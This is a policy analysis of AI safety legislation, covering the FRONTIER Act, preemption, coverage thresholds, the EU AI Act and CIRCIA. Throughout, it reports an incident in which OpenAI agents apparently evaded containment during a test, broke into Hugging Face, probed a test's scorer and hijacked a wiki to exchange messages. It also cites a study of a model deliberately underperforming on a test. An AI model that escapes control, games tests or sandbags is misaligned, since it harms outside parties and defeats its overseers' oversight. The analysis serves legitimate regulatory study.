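The bill would allow the secretary of commerce to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." It defines a catastrophic risk almost as SB 53 does, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It adds help with cyber weapons to SB 53's list of model behavior that qualifies.

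The break-in fits that list, as an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control, but its damage was far too small.

The secretary would need to show only a risk of such damage. In July a secretary could have argued that the same agents might have planted malicious code in software that thousands of companies download from Hugging Face. Attacks of that kind can do more than $1 billion of damage; NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, did an estimated $10 billion. But OpenAI's agents mostly sought information about a test's scorer, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. By the time the government could have known which company to address, OpenAI was already stopping the tests. The secretary would have to rescind an order once the risk had passed, so an order against OpenAI in late July would have been hard to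 justify.

A determined secretary could read the standard more loosely. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Because a catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm, a model could present one today even if the harm were years away, and "imminent" would add almost nothing. The drafters could fix this by requiring the harm, rather than the risk, to be imminent.

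An order would go through these stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing adequate evidence.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding on current facts, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.
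4. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows.

If a developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

A company's model could be offline for a month and a half before a judge considered the reasons for the order. By comparison, Anthropic's two models were offline for 18 days in June. The expiry dates are still an improvement on the Kill Switch Act, whose orders do not expire.

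An order could cover a company's internal use of a model, which matters because the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale. An order would also normally cover modified versions of the suspended model and new models trained largely on its output. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

The secretary could limit an order to one test or one group of users, but the legal standard is the same for pausing a single test as for a worldwide suspension. The facts of July 5 justified a pause until someone outside OpenAI had checked the repair, but one compromised internal service would hardly have proved an imminent catastrophic risk.

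The safety frameworks might provide a weaker substitute. Each framework must cover how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must comply with it. Commerce would set minimum requirements, which could include keeping a test stopped until an outsider approves the repair. The attorney general could then ask a court to make the developer comply. Bullock's example of why minimums matter is the AI company xAI, which satisfies SB 53 with a framework that describes its safety practices only superficially.

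The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock had criticized the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic as an improvised use of export controls that gave the company no due process. But the government could still use export controls if it gave another reason, such as foreign espionage.

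### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated June 2. According to Bullock, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had moved Trahan to support it. The draft's 45 sections also covered subjects such as schools and research computing. The sponsors took the part on frontier models and revised it for seven weeks in response to comments.

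| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Agency in charge | An existing center, with $100 million a year | A new under secretary, with no funding authorized |
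| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a violation of federal law | No provision |

The revision won over some critics. In a release from Trahan's office, carried by Capitol Releases, Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he still saw flaws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to another release on Capitol Releases.

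The Kill Switch Act seems to have had no such public round, and critics pointed out its exemption for tests only after the sponsors had introduced it. This comparison favors longer drafting, but the extra time may not be what produced the better definition of an incident, because the FRONTIER Act's drafters could copy from SB 53 and remove the injury requirements that had narrowed it. The text on Trahan's website is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on July 22, the morning after OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters probably settled the definition before anyone knew about the break-in.

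After seven weeks, the bill still did not provide for an agency able to run its system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary's post. The bill authorizes no money and no special hiring, and the fees it allows would pay only for the register of developers. The new office would have 180 days to write most of the rules and start receiving reports.

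The posted text also contains mistaken cross-references. The definitions are numbered from 1 to 22, but other sections refer to them by letter. Each letter's position in the alphabet matches the definition's number, so "subsection (l)" refers to the twelfth definition, frontier model. Evidently someone renumbered the list without updating the references, and a court could easily correct them.

Other drafting errors could matter more. The list of provisions enforced by fines includes the paragraph on state attorneys general, which places no duty on developers, but omits the next paragraph, which requires very large developers to keep records for five years. The definition of an affiliate covers only companies linked "through an intermediary," so read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A developer could argue that such a subsidiary's spending doesn't count toward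 the tiers.

It is unclear whether the official print repeats these errors. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no committee action after the bill's referral on the day it was introduced, so no committee had corrected them.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. This looks deliberate, and the sponsors may have wanted to assure small companies that an agency could not extend the law to them. Yet the same provision directs the under secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. If a method appeared next year that produced today's best models with a tenth of the operations, some would fall below 10^26 operations,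 and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

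Requiring the government to go to court first protects a company from a hostile or mistaken secretary, a danger Anthropic had reason to take seriously after June. But it slows the government when speed matters, and in the first days of an incident the government may have little evidence beyond what the developer has told it. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because its provisional orders can run for weeks without review by a judge.

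A compromise could follow Dodd-Frank's liquidation authority, which gives a judge 24 hours to rule. A similar deadline for AI would give a company a hearing within a day and delay the government only briefly. The choice of procedure would probably have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because the government would have struggled to show a catastrophic risk under either bill.

### Overriding state laws

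The dispute over preempting state laws began before the break-in and may decide whether the bill passes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported early objections to the June draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

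Readers disagreed about which laws the June draft would override. The Examiner reported that it would leave laws such as Illinois's SB 315 in place. Bullock thought courts would consider a law's effect as well as its wording, citing a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On that approach, the draft would have overridden much more than state laws on frontier models, probably including some laws to protect children. Bullock considered the draft harmful overall as written, but he would have accepted an override limited to the subjects the federal law regulated.

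The July bill comes close to that. It bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the bill. But a state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing "new."

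Replacing SB 53 with the FRONTIER Act would be an improvement for an event like the break-in, because developers would have to report more events and report them sooner. The case for a federal law is also partly practical. Bullock argues that no state can match the federal government's capacity to write technical rules and supervise auditors. Many sponsors want to spare companies from having different duties in every state, although California, New York and Illinois already share one definition of a critical safety incident.

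However, the override protects developers of any AI model, while the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier models. A state could not require a company to report a dangerous loss of control over a model just below 10^26 operations, and no federal law would require it either. This gap would grow each time the under secretary raised the computing threshold. The bill also does not tie the override to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the publication requirements as compelled speech, the ban on state laws might survive.

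California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. OpenAI could still object if a state court ordered outside audits, but an order to contain agents better would fall outside the three barred subjects.

On November 19, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised summary. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor." Trahan had not published bill text by late November. The change moves Trahan closer to Lieu, who told Bloomberg Government that month that he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. The prospect of a Democratic House in January probably made it easier to ask for a floor. A floor also removes much of what companies hoped to gain from a single standard,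 and Obernolte, who spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state laws, may not accept it.

A federal floor would also require someone to decide which law is more protective. If California widened SB 53 to cover every theft of model weights and every loss of control, including at companies below the federal computing threshold, but kept its 15-day deadline, its law would cover more incidents than the federal one but give companies longer to report them.

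## Defining coverage by company, computing power, capability or event

Whether a state law protects people better than a federal one depends partly on whom each covers. The laws and bills so far decide this using a mixture of tests. SB 53 combines computing power, revenue and a list of events, while the two federal bills combine revenue with the cost or amount of computing power. European law gives more weight to what a model can do. Drafters can combine these tests freely, but each test has weaknesses.

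### By company

A law can cover every organization above a certain size or level of spending, whatever models it builds. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest case for this approach. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

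Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument for regulating companies is that many dangers do not come from a single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might also run hundreds of small models that together are more dangerous than one large model. A rule about models above some threshold would not cover any of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulating each drug works well because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A law about models also has to say when a modified model becomes a new one, whereas a law about companies can require regular reports on whatever they are building.

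The break-in at Hugging Face supports defining coverage by company. OpenAI's worst mistakes were in how it ran a test and responded to alarms, and neither depended on the prototype's size or on any plan to release it. But company coverage determines only who has duties. SB 53 covered OpenAI and still missed the break-in because its list of events was too narrow.

Revenue is easy to check, but it measures past sales, and a developer can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without a product. A laboratory like that would have no duties under the AI Kill Switch Act and only the lightest under the FRONTIER Act. A spending test would cover it. The words "plans to spend" also make the law apply from the start of the first year of heavy spending.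 Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, failed before the bank rules fully applied to it.

Fixed spending thresholds go out of date quickly, however. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing power, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending for all of 2023 would have fallen below a $1 billion threshold, but at its current rate it would pass that threshold in about nine days. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected a company-based test to need changing less often than a model-based one. That is probably true of a test based on which companies lead the field, but not of one based on how much they spend. The error is at least on the safer side, since an outdated threshold still covers the big companies and only adds smaller ones.

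The obvious way to evade a company test is to split the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this, for example through banking law's common-control tests, and that so few companies work at the frontier that anyone trying it would be easy to spot. This seems right if the statute defines affiliates properly, which the posted text of the FRONTIER Act does not quite do.

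Two other ways around their clause look harder to block. The clause counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building broadly capable models, so a company could describe its work as narrower than it is. A cloud provider might also give a laboratory computing power in return for shares, and the laboratory could then record little spending unless the law counts the value of that computing power.

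Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the biggest developers will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. For models those rules don't cover, they wrote that "we do not have any very good answer."

### By computing power

American laws set their threshold at 10^26 computing operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the American number comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025.

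Compute thresholds became popular for good reasons. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that computing power is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, that it correlates strongly with what a model of a given type can do, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out training runs that large, and only once or twice a year, and that a government can require a risk assessment before training begins. This last point may be the best argument for compute thresholds, because a developer knows its computing budget long before it knows what the model will be able to do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the approach "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and treats the threshold as a way to choose models for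 closer attention, not as a finding that they are dangerous.

The problem with computing-power thresholds is that the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, at an uncertain rate. An influential 2024 paper put the rate at about threefold a year. Anson Ho, who co-wrote it, has since given a best guess of about tenfold for Epoch AI, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated the rate relevant to a legal threshold, which is how much less computing power developers need each year to match abilities that others have already reached. It got 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averaged the data.

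If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* operations.

| Yearly fall | Time until 10^25 is enough | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 60× | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

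The last row is not a reliable projection over three years, but even under the older threefold estimate, the model falls below the European threshold in a little over two years.

Ho cautions that published estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and rest on little data. Ho also notes that some of the gains may come from a few design changes that help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If this holds generally, small developers gain less than the average suggests, and thresholds become outdated more slowly than the table shows. But Ho thinks better training data matters at least as much, and small developers can often copy or buy it.

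Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computing power. At that ratio, a distilled copy of a model trained with 10^26 operations would need 3 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them and adopted California's wording.

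Models also do better when they use more computing power on each answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first major model built around this, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold while beating many frontier models at coding. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using much more computing power after training could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it, although the gains level off with many current techniques. It suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Legislators have not adopted this idea. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing regimes and found that none bases a duty on the computing power a model uses once it is running.

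A training-compute threshold applies equally to one copy of a model and to the 700 or so copies that attacked Hugging Face together in July.

A computing threshold misses some dangerous models and will cover many ordinary ones. Epoch AI projects 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. For the lower European threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Adding a cost test, such as the $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act, reduces the number of models covered, but it excludes more models as computing gets cheaper.

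A developer can stay below a computing-power threshold in several ways. *Beyond Training* lists four that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using much more computing power when the model is run. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training computation, so including it will rarely push a model over the threshold. A company near the threshold will also settle unclear counting questions in its own favor. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two: whether the total should include the computing power that generated artificial training data, and whether it should include the part of a failed run that engineers had to repeat.

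### By capability

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. In principle, a capability threshold avoids the problems of compute thresholds, because models that can do the same dangerous things get the same treatment however their developers trained them.

The difficulty with defining coverage by capability is proving what a model can do. A model that passes a test can do that task under those conditions. Failure proves much less, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. In a 2024 experiment, the safety group Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and told it in an accompanying document that a score above 50% would lead its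 developers to remove the skill. The model deliberately did worse. The setting was artificial, but it closely resembled a legal capability threshold. A law can therefore reasonably impose duties because of a success, but it should be much slower to lift them because of a failure.

Test results also come late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure and may still be changing. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet in May were still in training, so a threshold that depends on testing the finished model would not yet have covered them.

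Their other objection is that defining coverage by capability gives a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring it under regulation. Most of what the public now knows about these abilities comes from developers' own tests, so a law that discouraged testing would do real damage. A duty that California dropped from SB 53 had a similar weakness. It would have required developers to report a model that reached their own danger threshold, and a developer could have avoided reporting by setting that threshold high.

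The incentive problem mostly disappears if a separate criterion decides who must carry out the evaluations. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 uses computing power as that criterion. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in government testing for risks including loss of control and "scheming behavior." The results would inform what the government does next.

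A threshold for hacking ability has another drawback, which became visible only in July 2026. ExploitGym was a capability test, and a law with such a threshold would require other developers to run tests much like it. Without rules on containing the models during testing, the law could lead to more break-ins of the kind it was meant to prevent.

### By event

The last approach, coverage by event, has no threshold for companies or models. Whoever has the accident must report it, just as a driver must report a serious crash whatever the size of the car. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in Biometric Update, argues that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough" and wants reports of harmful events as well. As training gets cheaper, a law based on events would still apply, even if a student's distilled model broke into a hospital's computers.

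*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI.

When a law has no other threshold, its coverage depends entirely on how it defines the event, so small changes in wording matter a great deal. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers computer networks generally, defines an incident to include events that could have had a harmful effect. Amendments in the House of Lords, recorded in UK Parliament papers from August 2026, would limit this to events that have had such an effect or are likely to. On June 27, an alert at OpenAI concerned agents misusing an internal service. The misuse could clearly have harmed outsiders, but the staff on call thought the test could safely continue, so they would hardly have called harm likely. The broader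 wording would have required a report then, two weeks before the attack, but the narrower wording probably would not have.

The usual objection to defining coverage by event is the burden on small developers. Only a developer that has an incident must report one, but every developer has to know the rule and keep good enough records to notice an incident. A university group that fine-tunes a downloaded model may not know the rule or keep such records. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) describes a similar problem in Europe, where researchers who post their models online alongside a paper may be liable under the Act, even though it was meant not to interfere with science. A fine of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, might scare a company with six employees into not reporting an incident.

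A law can reduce this burden and still cover small developers. It can keep reports to one page, limit fines to large companies, as SB 53 does, and require small developers to report only events that affect outsiders. With that last limit, near misses at small companies would go unreported.

A company can evade a rule triggered by an event by not looking for such events, or by describing an escape as part of a test. Broad coverage partly prevents this, because the victim can report too. If an agency had received both Hugging Face's report and reports from OpenAI about June 27 and July 5, it might have connected them before OpenAI did on July 20.

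### The European Union's hybrid

The EU AI Act combines several of these approaches. It places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk," meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this definition. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its size, test results and number of users.

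This is better than a bare threshold because a distilled model below the threshold can still come under the law. Its weakness is the rebuttal, which lets a developer benefit from poor test scores, although the Commission makes the final decision.

Companies have to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay," as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The definition, as the website Agent Liability EU paraphrases it, covers events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. It is much broader than SB 53's list, since it includes property damage with no fixed minimum, but it omits near misses. The law is also not entirely clear about how grave an event must be,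 according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. OpenAI did file one about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when that report arrived.

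The greater obstacle is the EU AI Act's exclusion for research. As Apollo Research quotes it, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service." Its preamble extends the exclusion to product-oriented testing. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before release. The exclusion does not cover testing in "real-world conditions," but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, not escapes.

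The Commission is now testing how far the exclusion goes. On August 2, 2026, it gained enforcement powers over these models, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office has since sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. One subject is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

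Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers an escaped model, based on reporting by Euronews. A Commission official said that "we won't enforce in the testing phase," but that the law applies once a model escapes and affects the European market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a lawyer in Ireland, answered that the Act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing" and that calling an escaped model "put into service" is a stretch.

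Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exclusion depends on whether a company has supplied or used the model, and a break-in does not count as supplying it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. Apollo Research reads the Act as covering some internal use, but calls the position of general-purpose models uncertain. On these readings, the Act might cover a prototype that OpenAI's staff used for their own work, but is less likely to cover one that was only being tested.

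The Commission has a stronger case with the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had been on general sale since July 9, so if Europeans could use it from that day, the exclusion for unreleased models no longer applied. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the prototype had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, asked the Commission to clarify the exemption and told MLex (2026) that a very broad reading of it would mean the law needs updating.

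### Britain's proposal for data centers

Some British legislators want to regulate the data centers where AI models run. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centers under existing network security rules, as the minister Kanishka Narayan explained in a debate carried by Parallel Parliament (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel drew up an amendment with the campaign group ControlAI that would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or the AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency" (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. Another Lords amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would replace the size threshold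 with a judgment about consequences, covering a data center of any electrical capacity if an incident there would probably have a significant impact.

Regulating data centers helps in an emergency because officials need not know who trained a model or how. But the power covers only data centers in Britain, and using it could disrupt other services in the same building, such as a hospital's records. It could have helped Hugging Face only if the agents were running in Britain, which no published account suggests. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by September ministers were also considering a power to restrict access to dangerous AI systems, which would not depend on where the computers are.

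### The break-in under each approach

The table leaves aside what each law would have required of OpenAI and looks only at coverage.

| Approach | OpenAI and GPT-5.6 Sol | The unreleased prototype | Similar incident it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, by spending | Covered | Covered, as part of the company's work | A break-in by a small company's model |
| Company, by revenue | Covered | Covered, as part of the company's work | One at a well-funded laboratory with no sales |
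| Computing power (10^25 or 10^26) | Probably covered | Probably covered | One by a distilled model, or by many small models together |
| Capability | Covered if earlier tests had shown dangerous hacking ability | Probably not yet, since the test was still running | One by a model that nobody had tested, or that held back |
| Event, counting near misses | Covered from June 27 | Covered from June 27 | One that nobody notices |
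| EU AI Act | Probably covered from July 9, if the damage was "serious" | Disputed | One by an unreleased model during a test |
| UK data center power | Not covered, unless the agents ran in Britain | Not covered, unless the agents ran in Britain | Any that runs on computers abroad |

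## Leaving the definitions to an agency

Any fixed threshold for AI companies or models will eventually need changing, and legislatures change thresholds slowly. Congress took eight years to raise Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold. A legislature can instead set a purpose and have an agency write the definitions and revise them as the technology changes.

An agency can hire engineers, read confidential reports and amend a rule without a vote in Congress. But most federal rules are slow to make. The agency publishes a proposal, collects and answers comments, sends the final text to the White House for review, and often has to defend it in court. Companies can lobby at nearly every stage. The president chooses the heads of most agencies, so a definition can change with each administration, as the tests for designating financial companies did.

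### The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to decide most of what the act covers. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the act to two attacks. In 2020 Russian spies got into several federal agencies through tampered updates to SolarWinds software. In May 2021 criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. Colonial shut its pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It told the FBI, but no law required it to tell CISA.

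The act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), requires a covered entity to report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The entity must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress set both deadlines and barred CISA from shortening the first, but it largely left CISA to decide who has to report and what. A covered entity is an organization in a critical infrastructure sector, such as energy or health care, "that satisfies the definition established by the Director" of CISA. The Director also defines "covered cyber incident."

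Congress required the director to define covered entities by considering how much harm an attack on an organization could do, how likely attackers are to target it, and how far the damage could disrupt critical infrastructure. A reportable incident must involve at least a substantial loss of data or service, a disruption of operations, or a break-in through a supplier. The act mentions ransomware and supply chains, so it fits both Colonial and SolarWinds. It excludes events that "imminently, but not actually," endanger a system, so CISA cannot require reports of near misses.

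CISA had 42 months to complete the rule. The dates below come mainly from *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and the Federal Register's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
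| March 15, 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law. |
| April 4, 2024 | CISA publishes its proposed rule, about three weeks late. |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule. |
| February 13, 2026 | CISA announces seven public meetings on the rule's "scope and burden." |
| February 14 – April 30, 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security's funding lapses, and CISA does not hold the meetings. |
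| May 2026 | A new target date passes. |
| June 15–18, 2026 | CISA holds the meetings online. |
| September 2026 | Another target date passes. |
| October 1, 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review. |
| November 10, 2026 | The review is still pending. |

The White House review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), so it could last until late December. The text under review is not public. In October, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's notice to clients, advised companies to ask the reviewers for meetings about the rule's scope and cost.

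The delay does more damage here than it would under most laws, because CIRCIA's duties begin only on the dates the final rule sets. More than five years after the attack on Colonial, the act still requires nothing of pipeline companies. Mascellino notes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA.

Pipelines got their own rule much sooner. Three weeks after the attack, TSA ordered the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, using the power to issue urgent rules that Congress had given it after September 11. This older and broader delegation closed the original gap in weeks, while the law Congress wrote for the purpose has yet to take effect.

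### Disputes over CIRCIA's scope

CISA's proposal covers any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. Poireault gives an estimate of 316,000 organizations, including 72,000 defense contractors that already report to the Defense Department. At the June meetings, many speakers wanted CISA to drop the size criterion. The act's instructions give them some support, since size is only a rough guide to how much harm an attack could do. But the size criterion is easier to apply, because a company can check its size in minutes and might need a lawyer to work out how much the country depends on it.

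The proposed definition of an incident drew similar complaints. A covered company would have to report a serious attack even on systems unrelated to critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *CISA's incident reporting requirements go too far, trade groups and lawmakers say* reported that trade groups for electricity, telecommunications and finance told a 2024 House hearing that the draft required far too much. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, quotes Representative Yvette Clarke, CIRCIA's lead sponsor, as telling a hearing that "we did not intend to subject everyone or every incident to reporting."

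Senator Gary Peters, who then chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, made the same point in the committee's *Letter to CISA on CIRCIA NPRM* (2024). He called the proposal "overbroad" because it would count temporary disruptions when Congress had meant significant ones. The act supports both readings. It limits reports to "substantial" incidents, but its list of what qualifies includes "a disruption of business or industrial operations" with no minimum. Peters also feared that CISA would receive more than the 200,000 reports a year he said it expected, but the proposed rule estimated about 210,000 reports over eleven years, so the letter seems to give the total as a yearly figure. Jaikaran (2024), in *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service brief, reports that CISA estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over eleven years, or roughly $12,000 per report.

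Clarke and Peters could complain about the definitions without offering better ones because Congress had left the wording to CISA. When speakers in June asked CISA to narrow the rule, its officials kept asking them for proposed language and objective criteria. Fein and colleagues took this as a sign that CISA might clarify details but did not expect large changes.

CIRCIA would have been a poor fit for the break-in at Hugging Face even with a rule in force, because it requires victims to report. Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in if it counted as a covered entity. OpenAI could have been required to report only the attack on its own network. CIRCIA's exception for testing is much better than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. It excludes intrusions carried out in good faith at the request of the system's owner. Hugging Face had not requested the intrusion, so OpenAI could not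 have used the exception.

### What the Supreme Court now allows

From 1984 to 2024, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. A court should then respect the agency's definition as long as it stays within the limits Congress set and the agency has explained it reasonably.

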